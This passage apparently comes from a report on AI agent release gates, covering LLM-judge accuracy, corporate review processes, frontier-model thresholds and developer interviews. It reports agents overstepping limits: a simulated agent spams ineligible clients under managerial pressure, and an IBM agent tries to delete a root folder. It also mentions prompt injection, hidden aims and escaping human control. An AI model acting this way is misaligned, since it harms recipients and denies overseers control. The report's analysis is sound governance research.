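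The simple rule compares whether the task called for a change to the database with whether the agent made one. It caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model, though it can't determine whether a permitted change was the right one. People found something wrong with the decision to change the data or leave it alone in 53 episodes, and the rule missed 29 of them. To use the rule, a company has to specify whether a change should occur for each type of request, which takes some effort but no new science.

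Im acknowledges the limits of his results. All the judges came from one company, there were only 11 forbidden changes, and only Im and a colleague labelled the episodes. Judges from other developers, or with better instructions, may do better. Whatever the exact error rate, his advice not to decide a release on an unvalidated judge's score alone seems sound.

Im also tested what he calls gates, which are runtime controls that apply to single actions and not to releases. One checks the evidence before the agent changes the database, another asks the agent to correct a rejected change, and a third stops the conversation and hands it to a person. Forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of episodes without these controls, and adding the controls did not reduce that rate by a statistically significant amount. In two retail episodes that Im traced, the checking model rejected legitimate requests because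 it received a shortened record that left out the order's status or the customer's identity check. Someone responsible for a release gate could have found this fault by testing the controls along with the agent.

### Gates that people have built

The most direct objection to the immaturity explanation is that working gates exist. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes one for a marketing assistant made up of eight specialised agents. Whenever developers merged a change into the main version, software ran a set of test questions and chose between promoting the version, holding it for engineers to examine, and rolling it back. To pass, a version had to:

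- complete at least 80% of the tasks;
- keep track of the conversation in at least 90% of the research tests that had earlier messages;
- answer within 15 seconds in 95% of cases;
- pass at least 95% of the safety tests;
- cite a source in at least 80% of the answers that needed one.

The gate rolled back a version if any result fell below 70% of its required percentage. Over four weeks and 38 runs, it promoted 36 versions, held none and rolled back two. Both of the rolled-back versions cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them, and ordinary software tests would have passed them. A typical run took about seven minutes, which was quick enough to use the gate on every change.

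Both rollbacks came in the first two runs. After that the gate never stopped anything, which may mean that the assistant was good or that the thresholds were easy to meet. Task success averaged 98%, so it could have dropped by 17 points without triggering a hold. Two people graded 60 answers without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed with the verdicts in 67% and 63% of cases, and the second person's agreement was no better than chance. The gate also measured things the graders couldn't see from the text, such as speed. The assistant had no outside customers yet, so nobody knows how well the promoted versions would have served them.

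*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious design that an Italian IT consulting firm uses in client work. The gate assesses systems that look up documents and answer questions from them, which are simpler than most agents. It can promote a version, block it, ask for manual review or mark it "not evaluable", and missing evidence can never lead to promotion. Before an LLM judge can block a version, the firm must compare the judge's verdicts with human ones, ideally on 100 or more cases from the client's field. It must repeat the comparison whenever the judge's model changes.

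The researchers' tests show why they insist on this. A cheap judge produced perfectly formatted verdicts with plausible explanations. But when given one answer that the documents supported and one that they didn't, it rated the supported one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, a stronger judge, did so 78% of the time overall, but only 62% of the time on legal contracts.

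However, good procedure cannot make up for a small test set. Zeloni and colleagues simulated versions that were truly 5 points worse than the ones they replaced, using 20 to 200 test cases. The gate's stricter setting still promoted 22% to 35% of them, while a crude rule that promotes any version whose score drops by no more than 3 points promoted 29% to 42%. The stricter setting also blocked 24% to 49% of unchanged versions or sent them to review. These results are expected, since even 200 cases are far fewer than the 690 given by the sample-size formula. The published evaluation doesn't cover any real release decisions because the client data are confidential.

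*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* proposes a readiness score called the ProofAgent Index. The paper's author works at ProofAgent.ai, the company behind the index. The index combines four marks out of 100, for the agent's behaviour, its instructions and tools, its compliance evidence, and the organisation's control over it. The author scored 12 combinations of model, field and working conditions, then tested each with a new set of ten adversarial turns. When each combination that failed this test was compared with each that passed, the failing one had the lower score in 31 of the 32 pairs and tied in the other.

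This near-perfect result is less convincing than it sounds because the same software produced the scores, the test questions and the final verdicts. Six of the eight failures were agents with deliberately weak instructions and controls, which are easy to identify. The other two scored about 70 and exactly 80, enough for the label "ready with caveats". One of these, a healthcare agent, scored only 52 for behaviour but more than 90 on each of the other three marks. Good paperwork had raised the overall score of an agent that behaved badly, which the index is meant to prevent.

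### Where a gate is already practical

The three systems show that engineers can write criteria, run the tests automatically and stop a bad version, but not that this works for any agent. Maiorano's marketing assistant had not reached customers, Zeloni and colleagues tested their statistical gate on simulated results, and the ProofAgent agents faced only artificial tests. None of the three studies followed a released agent to see whether the gate had made the right decision.

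Existing testing methods are good enough when the agent's task has a checkable outcome and the failure is large or fairly frequent. Such tasks include issuing refunds, booking appointments and changing customer records. Even a small test will catch an agent that suddenly stops citing its sources. The methods are much weaker at detecting a drop of two or three points in an agent's score, ruling out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 runs, or judging work on which experts disagree.

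Where measurement is poor, it affects only a gate's criteria and evidence. A company can still name the person who can refuse a release and record her decision without any statistics. It can also limit the criteria to what the tests can support. For example, a company with an agent that writes market reports could require two named editors to read 60 drafts, and could limit the first release to ten clients if the editors disagree. If all 60 drafts were acceptable, the company could rule out only a failure rate of 5% or more, but it would have a gate, and the editors could read the drafts in a few days.

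## The view that large firms have gates outsiders cannot see

In a large company, launching a product usually takes approval from more than one team. Security specialists look for ways to break in, privacy staff check what personal data the product handles, lawyers read the terms, and a manager approves the date. Some companies have added a responsible-AI review. According to the hidden-controls explanation, agents go through these reviews too, and most of the gates that seem to be missing exist but are unpublished.

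Companies have good reasons to keep their release gates private. A list of the tests they run would show attackers what they had not tested. If the retailer's head of payments writes down that she accepts up to 100 wrong refunds a year, her note helps her colleagues, but it could also help the lawyer of a customer who sues. Regulators can accuse a company of deceiving customers if it advertises a safety procedure and then skips it. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company decides whether to release its most advanced models, commits the company to publishing information about each model's risks while taking care to protect commercial secrets and details that could endanger security. Companies have the least reason to publish a decision not to release a product, because it tells customers that the product failed.

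These reasons explain why a company might not disclose its gate, but a company without one would also say nothing. Companies that have described their reviews, such as Microsoft and the German business-software company SAP, provide better evidence.

### Reviews at Microsoft and SAP

Microsoft introduced its internal rules for AI, the Responsible AI Standard, in 2019 and has recently rewritten them. Some requirements apply to every model, platform or application, and others only to particular cases, including agents. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), a team preparing a generative AI product answers a few factual questions, and its answers determine which requirements it must meet. Teams submitted nearly 2,500 products and features between July 2025 and June 2026, and about 30% involved agents.

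A product needs a further "Sensitive Use" review if its use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft carried out more than 450 of these reviews in the same year. One was for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings from a user's work account. Microsoft's specialists decided that the main risks were harmful content, inaccuracy, prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The product team designed tests for these risks and added safeguards, such as having the agent ask before sending a message the user hadn't already authorised. Microsoft released the agent through an early programme in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June.

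This account shows that an agent at a large firm can go through a substantial review that most customers never hear about. It is less clear whether the review was a release gate. Microsoft reports that Cowork showed "a higher degree of resistance" to the tested risks, but doesn't give Cowork's scores or the scores required. It also doesn't name anyone who could have refused the release.

The company describes a clearer rule for another agent, which answers questions about products and prices on its website. Its teams run automated tests for safety and for whether answers are based on source material, and they "halt deployment if quality bars are not met". The agent's release therefore depends on an evaluation, but outsiders can't see how high the bars are.

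Microsoft also reviews agents that only its employees use. According to *Responsible AI*, an account by Microsoft's IT department, teams must use a tool to register every AI project during the design phase. Before launch, they submit detailed documents on the data involved, the possible harms and the safeguards. Specialists in responsible AI, security and privacy then examine any project that is sensitive or uses generative AI. The department's agents include one that reports burnt-out lights and another that tells staff where on campus they can get teriyaki that day. A project may go live once it has cleared all the reviews. This implies that somebody can withhold clearance, but the department doesn't say who. It also insists that the stages are not hurdles, though that may just be a friendly way to describe a strict rule.

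SAP does name its decision-maker, the AI Ethics Steering Committee, which approves high-risk uses of AI. SAP states that reviewers may escalate or stop these uses. A use counts as high-risk if, for example, it processes personal data or SAP expects it to make automated decisions, so the category should include many agents. In SAP's *From Assistive AI to Agentic AI*, its head of AI, Walter Sun, says that ethics reviews are mandatory for all agentic uses.

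The required evidence is an impact assessment, which every team must complete at the beginning of development, according to *SAP AI Ethics Handbook* (Lombana Diaz and Welsch, 2023). In an older SAP article, the committee likewise assesses high-risk uses "before development can continue". At that point the committee can reject a proposal for an agent that ranks job applicants, but it can't know how often the finished agent will rank them badly. The review becomes a release gate only if the team has to return with test results for the version it wants to launch. The handbook also covers later stages of development, but only as a general guide that does not replace any existing procedure.

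Neither company is typical. Lombana Diaz and Welsch cite an assessment of 2,972 companies in which only 12.4%, including SAP, had a policy to ensure human oversight of AI. A company without such a policy could still have a gate for its agents, but it would be unwise to assume most large firms have reviews like these.

### How developers gate their most capable models

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, have published more complete procedures. During training, after it, and again before deployment, Microsoft staff use general tests of reasoning, planning, tool use and software engineering to look for early signs of dangerous abilities. If a model shows such signs, testers try to bring out everything it can do, for instance by training it further or connecting it to tools. They then rate each dangerous ability on a four-level scale. The levels for cyberattacks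 are as follows.

| Rating | What the model can do | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Gather public information about threats, but not meaningfully plan or carry out an attack | Release under the ordinary rules |
| Medium | Help an unskilled person with low-level attacks such as phishing, by automating parts of the work | Release under the ordinary rules |
| High | Give someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with a highly disruptive attack | Further review and safeguards |
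| Critical | Give an unskilled person meaningful help in finding and exploiting major weaknesses, or let well-funded experts devise new attacks on well-defended targets | Further review and safeguards |

A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring its rating down to medium or low, and staff retest the model to check that the safeguards worked. They send the results to the executives responsible for AI governance, with a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. Those executives or their delegates make the final decision. Microsoft has committed to pausing a model's development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk far enough.

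On paper, this is nearly a full release gate, with criteria, evidence, a decision-maker and documents showing what the decision was based on. The criteria are loose, since people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" help. Microsoft also tracks two abilities for which it has not yet set thresholds: manipulating people and escaping human control.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases. Google also sets capability thresholds, and when it launched Gemini 3, it published a report explaining why it had judged the model safe to deploy.

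The most convincing evidence that such decisions can hold back a product comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 it restricted its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. These organisations, including Microsoft, received access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use. It said in the announcement that safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model.

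Anthropic gave up sales when it restricted Mythos Preview, so the decision is better evidence of a gate than a written policy that nobody has had to apply. It also resembles the refund agent's case, in which the first version was held back and a later one was released with a new control. But the restriction alone doesn't show whether a threshold written in advance required it or whether executives decided after seeing the results.

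### What a model's approval leaves untested

A refund agent could run on a model that passed all of these tests and still pay refunds the retailer forbids. The tests measure whether the model could help someone build a weapon or attack critical infrastructure, not whether an agent follows a particular retailer's rules.

Model tests do sometimes run the model as an agent. Microsoft tells its testers to connect a model to whatever tools bring out the ability they are measuring, or to have several copies work together. These tests are meant to estimate how much harm a capable attacker could do with the model. They don't measure how often the agent will make mistakes with ordinary customers, which is what a retailer needs to know.

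The developers don't treat approval of a model as approval of the products built on it. Microsoft warns that whoever builds the model into a system will likely need to evaluate the remaining risks further. Google puts applications through separate launch reviews. In a filing with the OECD, which collects such reports from AI developers, Google describes testing before launch whether an application follows the policies that apply to it.

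A gate at the model provider can't replace one at the deployer, although the provider's work means that a retailer doesn't need to test whether its refund agent can design a pathogen. Microsoft sells Copilot Studio and Foundry, two platforms on which customers build agents. Its Responsible AI Standard covers what Microsoft develops and deploys, including the custom systems that its staff build for customers, which made up nearly 30% of the Sensitive Use reviews. If the retailer builds the refund agent itself on one of these platforms, only the retailer can decide whether the agent is ready.

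The explanation that controls exist but outsiders cannot see them is therefore most plausible for agents that large technology companies release under their own names. Outsiders have also studied these agents most closely, for example in the AI Agent Index. The explanation is weaker for the much larger number of agents that other companies configure for themselves.

### What Microsoft's own staff reported

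Company descriptions of a review show how it is supposed to work. *Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Nahar, Kästner and colleagues, 2024) draws on accounts from people who had to go through one. The researchers interviewed 26 Microsoft employees from 12 product teams that were adding language models to their products. They also emailed a survey to 12,878 people and received 332 responses, 182 of which covered work on language models.

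Van der Maden and colleagues misreport one of the study's results, citing it as finding that "only 36.3% have proper evaluation mechanisms". In the original table, the 36.3% appears beside the statement that many teams lack proper evaluation mechanisms or evaluate inconsistently. The survey asked people whether they agreed with such statements, so the figure seems to be the share who agreed. The other 63.7% did not necessarily have good mechanisms, since some may have had no opinion. The figure counts individual employees, not teams.

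Even on the more favourable reading, the study is evidence against a strong version of the hidden-controls explanation. Microsoft already had its Responsible AI Standard and had added requirements for generative AI in 2023. Yet more than a third of these respondents reported missing or inconsistent evaluation. Only 48.7% had adopted team standards for evaluation, and 29.6% ran automated evaluations on a schedule. One manager, asked about testing, wondered "What's the bar." The researchers cite ten of the 26 interviewees on bugs that had reached production.

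The interviews also revealed controls that few outsiders would have known about. Every team released new features through a series of "rings", starting with groups inside the company. Some teams then gave early access to customers who had signed confidentiality agreements. One participant recalled that a feature in an early ring was "pretty buggy", which the team learned before the public did. The researchers also list slow, bureaucratic compliance checks among the difficulties that participants confirmed, which suggests that employees could not ignore these checks.

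Microsoft therefore seems to have had both real reviews and patchy tests in 2024. A reviewer can require evidence, but that evidence will be weak if the product team can't measure quality reliably. Hidden controls and immaturity are both part of the explanation in such a company.

These results are old, and they concern language-model features in general, not agents. Fewer than 3% of recipients answered the survey, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply. Microsoft says its central testing platform has since been expanded to cover more risks and quality measures. Newer accounts from inside large firms are scarce. According to *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of software engineering agents, interview studies of AI-based software mostly predate the shift to agents.

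### Agents that never leave the company

A launch review protects customers, but an AI company can use a new agent for its own work long before launching it, or without ever launching it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, examined this "internal deployment" and concluded that its governance "appears absent" for the most advanced systems.

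Their main concern is that companies will use such systems to automate AI research. An agent that secretly pursued its own aims could then influence later systems and gain access to more computing power and data, without ever being on sale. A gate only at public launch would come too late to prevent this.

The word "appears" matters because Stix and colleagues acknowledge a large information gap and say there was no public evidence either way on whether companies examine internal systems less carefully. Their finding was what the AI Agent Index would call "None found" rather than "None".

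They recommend that companies test a system for hidden aims before employees start using it, and decide who may use it and for what. They also propose a board to oversee these decisions, and a system card for selected staff and government agencies before internal use begins. These steps would make the first internal use count as a release with its own gate.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models and to send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks. Outsiders can therefore learn that a procedure exists, but a developer can describe its procedure without giving anyone the power to block a release.

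Microsoft revised its framework for frontier models in February 2026, partly in response to this law and others, and added loss of human control to the dangers it tracks. Because its tests begin during training, they could reveal a problem before anyone uses the finished model. But the final executive decision comes before "deployment", and the framework doesn't make clear whether that term includes use by Microsoft's own staff. Stix and colleagues found a similar ambiguity when they examined more than 20 existing and proposed laws, most of which could be read as covering internal use.

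Microsoft has clearer rules for the AI applications it buys from other companies. The rewritten Standard has a chapter on deploying them, including for use by employees. It requires teams to assess the risks as Microsoft specifies, document those that remain and justify going ahead. So an office assistant from an outside supplier may have fuller risk records than an experimental model that the company's own researchers use every day.

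### When a review can stop a release

A company can hold every review it describes and still release whatever its product teams want. This can happen when a team decides how much scrutiny it gets. At Microsoft, a team's own answers determine which requirements apply, so a wrong answer could let an agent through with a lighter review. Microsoft has added quality checks for this reason.

The number of cases is also a difficulty, since nearly 2,500 submissions a year is about ten every working day. Reviewers can't repeat the tests for that many products, so they probably have to trust much of what the product teams send them. Microsoft at one point says teams submit these cases "to receive guidance from experts", and a team can ignore guidance unless someone has the authority to enforce it.

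Reviewers may also be too involved in the work to judge it independently. In Microsoft's IT department, many are "responsible AI champions", employees who review projects in their own part of the company and also advise the teams that build them. Early advice probably improves the agents, but a reviewer who has spent months helping to design an agent may find it hard to reject it just before launch, particularly if the company has already announced the date to customers.

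Microsoft's account of how it reviews releases gives the number of submissions but not how many its reviewers refused, delayed or sent back. The number of reviews alone doesn't show whether they work as a gate, and even a count of refusals would be hard to interpret. If reviewers refused none of the 450 sensitive cases, they might approve whatever they are given, or teams might know the rules well enough to fix problems before they submit.

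Histories of individual releases would be better evidence. For Copilot Cowork, the history would include the scores reviewers required, when they set them, the first results, any changes they demanded, and who approved the release. If the first version missed a required score and the launch waited until a later version reached it, the gate worked, even though nobody formally refused the release. The most persuasive cases would be ones where reviewers delayed a launch that a senior executive wanted. The record should also show when an executive overruled the reviewers, and why.

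Companies may already have much of this information. Microsoft's *Put responsible AI frameworks in action* describes how a reviewer consults past cases before passing a difficult one to a group of experts, which requires a record of earlier decisions. A company could publish how many submissions passed the first time, passed after changes, were withdrawn, or failed, and how often executives overruled the reviewers. Those totals would be of very little use to attackers or competitors.

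Review records don't include agents that nobody submitted. To find those, an auditor would have to start from a list of running agents and look for an approval dated before each one went live. If she chose 60 at random and found such an approval for every one, she could be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the company's agents had gone live without review. She could publish that result without disclosing any of the company's tests.

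## The view that gates rank low or have no owner

Suppose the refund agent is ready in November. The head of payments knows she could test it on 800 requests before release, but she puts this off until January because the Christmas rush is coming. At a rival retailer, nobody decides to delay testing, but the payments team assumes that the IT department approves new software, while the IT department assumes that the payments team approves anything that moves money. Both companies release an agent without a gate, and an outsider could not tell the two cases apart.

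The low-priority explanation covers both retailers, but they need different remedies. The retailer that postponed the testing would probably do it if it had two spare weeks or an order from the chief executive. At the rival, people would spend the spare weeks on something else, because none of them thinks the decision is theirs. We can't tell from reports of rushed deployments, such as those in Monte Carlo's survey, which of these problems a company has.

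### What IBM developers put first

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom had worked on reducing an agent's risks. The researchers organised the interviews around three barriers that earlier work had used to explain why people don't follow security advice: awareness, motivation and ability. A developer may not recognise a risk, may recognise it but choose to do other work, or may want to act but lack the means. Lack of motivation in this sense is close to low priority, and lack of ability is close to immaturity.

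Before the interview, each developer rated how relevant various agent risks were to their product. The researchers picked five of the relevant risks at random, and the developer ranked them by importance and explained the order. The developer then chose one risk the team had tried to reduce and drew a diagram of its causes, its possible consequences and the controls the team had applied to each.

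Developers ranked risks to the product's success highest. Fourteen weighed whether a risk would make the agent do its task badly, 13 whether it would put users off, 12 how bad a failure in live use would be, and 11 whether it could lead to legal or regulatory penalties. One developer gave a low rank to the risk that someone would exploit users' trust in the agent, because the team's road map did not address that problem until much later.

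The paper lists each person's five risks, apparently in ranked order. Of the first 20 people listed, eight included "incomplete AI agent evaluation", and four of those eight put it first. This is evidence against the idea that developers think testing is unimportant. But ranking a risk first in an interview doesn't commit anyone to fixing it, which would take engineers away from other work.

Developers also tended to rank a risk higher when they didn't know how to reduce it, and lower when the fix looked easy. One prioritized leaks of confidential company data because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Immature methods can therefore make developers pay more attention to a problem, even if they also make it harder to solve.

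Developers most often cited engineering cost as an obstacle to reducing risks. Lee and colleagues treat cost, time and ownership as problems of motivation. The table separates ownership from cost and time because a team can lack responsibility for a risk without having chosen to neglect it.

| Obstacle to reducing a risk | Developers who described it, out of 35 | Nearest explanation |
|---|---|---|
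| Engineering cost of adding and maintaining controls | 22 | Low priority |
| Controls that give inconsistent results | 17 | Immaturity |
| Limited ownership of the risk | 15 | No owner |
| Lack of mature controls | 13 | Immaturity |
| Controls that make the agent less useful | 12 | Low priority |
| Competing business priorities | 10 | Low priority |
| Lack of resources for assessing risk | 10 | Immaturity |
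| Time pressure | 9 | Low priority |

Since 22 and 17 add up to 39, at least four of the 35 people must have described both the engineering effort that controls require and their inconsistency. The two problems are also hard to separate, because a control takes more work to build when there is no reliable tool to start from. A developer working on a legal agent said there was "almost no way" to call an answer correct or incorrect, which is a problem of method. Another said that a team with too few engineers had "prioritized other functionalities first". A better test would not have changed that unless it was also very quick to set up.

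Where ownership was limited, the risk often came from a part of the agent that another team had built. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness that the tool's owners did not consider a priority, so the developer's team had to look for a workaround. Another developer promised to make the agent's behaviour as reproducible as possible, but said that whatever remained was "basically the organization's responsibility". Someone with authority over the whole agent could have held the release until the tool's owners fixed the weakness. Without such a person, the problem can remain in the product even if each team does its own part properly.

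IBM had an internal AI Ethics Board and company-wide AI governance tools at the time. The interviews therefore show that low priority, unclear ownership and immature methods can occur together in a large company that already has a body to oversee AI. Lee and colleagues did not assess how well the board and tools covered agents, so the interviews are not evidence that the board failed.

The study also doesn't show whether IBM's agents had release gates. The interviewers asked about risks and controls, but their protocol had no question about who could stop a launch. A developer who said a risk wasn't their responsibility may have had a manager who could hold the release and sometimes did. One developer had set a minimum score of 80% for an IT agent, reasoning that a worse agent would harm the customer's systems, but the paper doesn't make clear whether a launch depended on that score.

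All 35 developers worked for one company and had already dealt with agent risks, so they were probably more alert to them than most. The counts also include only the developers who raised a subject, so they may understate how common it is. The 13 people who did not mention engineering cost may still have faced it.

### A ranking that is easy to misread

The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that developers put gating last, but the sample is small. Of the 29 respondents with deployed agents who answered the question, 38% put "core technical performance" first among five categories, 17% (five people) put compliance and user trust first, and 3% (one person) put transparency and governance first. Even in a random sample of that size, one answer would be compatible with a true share of up to about 18%.

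Another problem is that the questionnaire asked people to sort the categories "from most to least important for ongoing development and production deployment", but Pan and colleagues report the answers as a ranking of challenges. They label the scale in one chart from most to least challenging. A bank's developers might consider regulatory compliance important but not challenging, because the bank has a department that deals with it.

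If respondents were thinking of challenges, a low rank could mean that they had neglected governance, solved it, or not yet needed it. Pan and colleagues warn that a low rank does not mean that a category is unimportant or resolved. Many of these teams had plausibly not yet needed governance, since 52% of the deployed agents served employees of the same organisation. Interviewed teams said they often started with employees because errors there did less damage and colleagues could step in. Such teams may not have had to answer a regulator's questions.

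The categories also split up the work of a release gate. "Transparency and governance" covers explaining an agent's decisions, avoiding bias and settling who is liable. "Testing and validation", which the questionnaire defines as simulating and verifying an agent's behaviour before deployment, is in another category with security and connections to older systems, and reliability is in core technical performance. The retailer's head of payments, who wants proof that the agent pays the right refunds, might well have put core technical performance first. The 3% is therefore almost no evidence of how highly these teams rank gates.

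### One agent, three companies

Ownership is harder to settle when several companies contribute to an agent. Staufer and colleagues give the example of Breeze, HubSpot's platform for building agents. As of the end of 2025, OpenAI supplied the model, HubSpot supplied the platform and the template prompts, and the customer filled in the templates and decided which events would start the agent and which actions needed approval. Approval was the default, but an agent that started automatically, for instance when someone changed a customer record, could run in the background without it.

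Staufer and colleagues call the result a joint product that neither HubSpot nor its customer can fully control or see. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the customer can't inspect how the model behaves. Staufer and colleagues warn that such arrangements can leave no single organisation clearly responsible.

The companies do assign responsibility on paper, though. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer "solely responsible" for how it uses the model's output and for judging whether that output suits its purpose. These are standard terms, and a large customer such as HubSpot may have negotiated others. HubSpot in turn leaves the last step to its own customers. In a guide to trying out AI features, its staff explain that every new automated workflow starts switched off and that clicking the "Turn on" button "is always your decision".

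That button is a natural place for a release gate. The guide recommends testing with invented records in a separate account, then running the workflow on a single contact before applying it to many. For the riskiest changes, it advises getting "a second pair of eyes". But a customer can press the button without following this advice. The customer also still has to write the criteria, keep a record and decide who is allowed to press the button.

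Leaving this decision to the deployer is reasonable, since only the deployer knows what the agent is supposed to do. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators also argue that the deployer should be responsible, not the company that sells the model. The governance specialists quoted there doubted that deployers could monitor every agent and feared that agents would keep giving themselves new tasks with no clear human owner to shut them down.

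A contract or a regulation can make the retailer responsible without determining whether the head of payments or the head of IT decides on release, which leaves the decision without a clear owner inside the company. Employees may then have to answer for an agent that they had no say in releasing. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) reports that, in the workplaces it covers, people's roles around an AI system often took shape only after deployment, and some workers had to explain its outputs or act on them without the authority to do so effectively. At the retailer, a refund clerk might have to apologise for the agent's mistakes but be unable to have it switched off.

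*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register in which every agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose written by that owner, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. The expiry date deals with agents that keep running after the person who set them up has changed jobs. The paper also cites a survey in which 82% of organisations had discovered unapproved agents at work, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting old agents down. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, so the figures are rough. The 82% includes any organisation that found at least one unapproved agent.

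### A simulated firm that left the purpose unstated

In *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, Voroshilov (2026) simulated what can happen when nobody at a small company writes down what an agent may do. The fictional company is a Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, outsourced IT, and a compliance consultant who comes in two days a month. Its agent can search 415 invented contact records, look up investment portfolios, read documents and send simulated emails. The agent's job is to send quarterly performance updates to existing clients who count as professional investors and have agreed to receive marketing. Only 14 people in the records used for the main comparison meet all three conditions.

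Voroshilov gave the agent one of two system prompts. One stated the task and the three conditions, and the other said only that the agent should "help the team with client communications and quarterly reporting". When the agent reported that it had finished, a simulated manager complained up to six times that it had reached too few people. The manager never told the agent to break a rule. In the most forceful message, the manager asked for "a serious number by end of day".

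The agent emailed ineligible people in four of 15 runs when the prompt included the conditions and in 13 of 15 when it didn't, a difference too large to put down to chance. In the worst run, it sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people. In Hong Kong, marketing to people without their consent can bring a fine of up to HK$500,000 and three years in prison.

Two figures in the paper's abstract need correcting against its results. The abstract gives two of 15 runs for the prompt with conditions, but those runs had only three complaints from the manager, so four of 15 is the fair comparison. The abstract also gives 94% as the share of the 220 recipients who had no demonstrable consent, but the detailed results give 131 people, or 60%. The 94% matches the share of recipients who were not among the 14 eligible clients, and some of those ineligible recipients had consented but failed another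 condition.

Voroshilov then added four controls to the agent with the vague prompt:

- a written purpose, which the model receives at every turn;
- a limit on the contact search, so that it cannot return ineligible people;
- a log that compares what the agent was authorised to do with what it did;
- a check on each email just before it goes out.

In 15 runs with all four in place, the agent never emailed an ineligible person, and in 13 of them it reached all 14 eligible clients. These runs took 19 to 25 steps. With only the log and the final check, runs took 38 to 51 steps, because the agent kept trying to email ineligible people and the check kept stopping it. Voroshilov therefore estimates that controlling what an agent is for takes about half as many steps as controlling each action. The estimate leaves out the time people spend writing the conditions, restricting the search and reading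 the log.

Voroshilov also concludes that each control is sufficient by itself, which goes further than the experiments support. The log did not change the agent's behaviour, the limit on the search was never tested alone, and a written purpose without the other controls still allowed four bad runs in 15.

Voroshilov calls the gap "a decision nobody made" and says that making it would take one paragraph in a configuration file. The experiment shows what can happen when nobody makes that decision, but not how often real companies fail to make it, because Voroshilov wrote the vague prompt and offers no data on the prompts that small firms use. Voroshilov also designed the records, the manager's messages and the controls, scored the results alone, and has a commercial interest in advising Hong Kong firms on AI governance. The main runs used only deepseek-chat. Two shortened runs with GPT-4o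 went wrong in the same way, but newer models may handle vague instructions better.

Even so, immature testing methods can't explain this failure. Anyone with the contact records could have listed the 14 eligible clients and compared the list with the agent's recipients. If an agent misbehaves in 13 of 15 runs, three test runs will reveal the problem more than 99% of the time, provided the tester thinks to play an impatient manager. The compliance consultant could probably have done this in an afternoon, but it wasn't her job.

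A supplier could not easily have done it for her, because the condition that the agent ignored depended on the firm's own records. With one set of records, the agent followed the consent rule but ignored the requirement that recipients be professional investors. With another, in which few clients had given consent, it ignored the consent rule in all 15 runs. A platform company that tested the agent on its own sample data might have found a different fault or none.

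### When a low rank makes sense

A company may have good reason to put a gate low on its list. Tests take staff time, a delay keeps a useful product from customers, and many agents can do little harm. A gate pays for itself on a given release if

p × L > C

where p is the chance that the gate stops a harmful version, L is the loss that this version would cause before someone noticed and repaired the damage, and C is the cost of the tests and the delay.

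Whether the refund agent's test is worth the money depends heavily on L. At the first version's rate of two in 300, 10,000 forbidden requests a year would lead to about 67 wrong payments, or £2,700 if the average refund is £40. The test set costs about £800 if staff paid £30 an hour need two minutes to agree on the right outcome for each of its 800 requests. That is worth paying if the wrong payments would go unnoticed for a year. If the accounts team would spot them within a month, the loss is only about £220, and the retailer might do better to release the agent and correct it later. But the retailer can reuse the test set for every new version.

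The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reasoned similarly when they released agents to their own employees first. HubSpot's guide also sorts uses of AI by how much they could affect and how hard they would be to reverse. According to the guide, HubSpot's customers can use the assistant to summarise a record or draft an email straight away, but they should rehearse automated changes to customer records in a test account and have a plan before deleting records or emailing customers on a large scale. A company that followed this advice would have good grounds for giving the summaries no gate.

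But withdrawing an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The Hong Kong firm could switch its agent off in seconds, but 220 emails would still be in other people's inboxes. Some of the IBM developers designed their agents so that every action could be undone, but two developers, including one who had done this, acknowledged that it isn't always possible. Another IBM developer's agent had alarmed the security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files. For an agent that can do that, L may be the cost of rebuilding the system.

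Someone also has to notice the failure. Each of the Hong Kong agent's emails was well written and gave the correct figures, so a manager reading them would have found nothing wrong. Someone would have had to compare the recipients with the list of eligible clients to find the problem. A company that plans to release first and repair later needs to know who will make that comparison and how soon.

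The calculation can also leave out harm to other people. The product team gains from an early launch, but a mistake may affect a customer who receives a message she never agreed to, or the clerk who has to handle her complaint. Giving release gates a low priority can then be rational for the team but bad for the company or the public.

None of this excuses a company where nobody has considered whether an agent needs a gate. Someone who knows what the agent can do and has the authority to accept the risk must decide that it doesn't need one. The decision can be short. An office manager might write that an agent only books meeting rooms, that a wrong booking wastes a few minutes, and that the agent can go live without tests. She should add that this holds only until someone lets the agent send email.

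## The view that other safeguards do the gate's work

A retailer could release its refund agent without the 800 test requests or the head of payments' approval and still have thought hard about what the agent might do. Suppose the payment tool rejects ineligible orders, never pays more than £50 at once, and stops for the day after paying out £2,000. The agent serves only 5% of customers at first, and an engineer can switch it off within a minute. The team knows it has no release gate but thinks these safeguards make one unnecessary.

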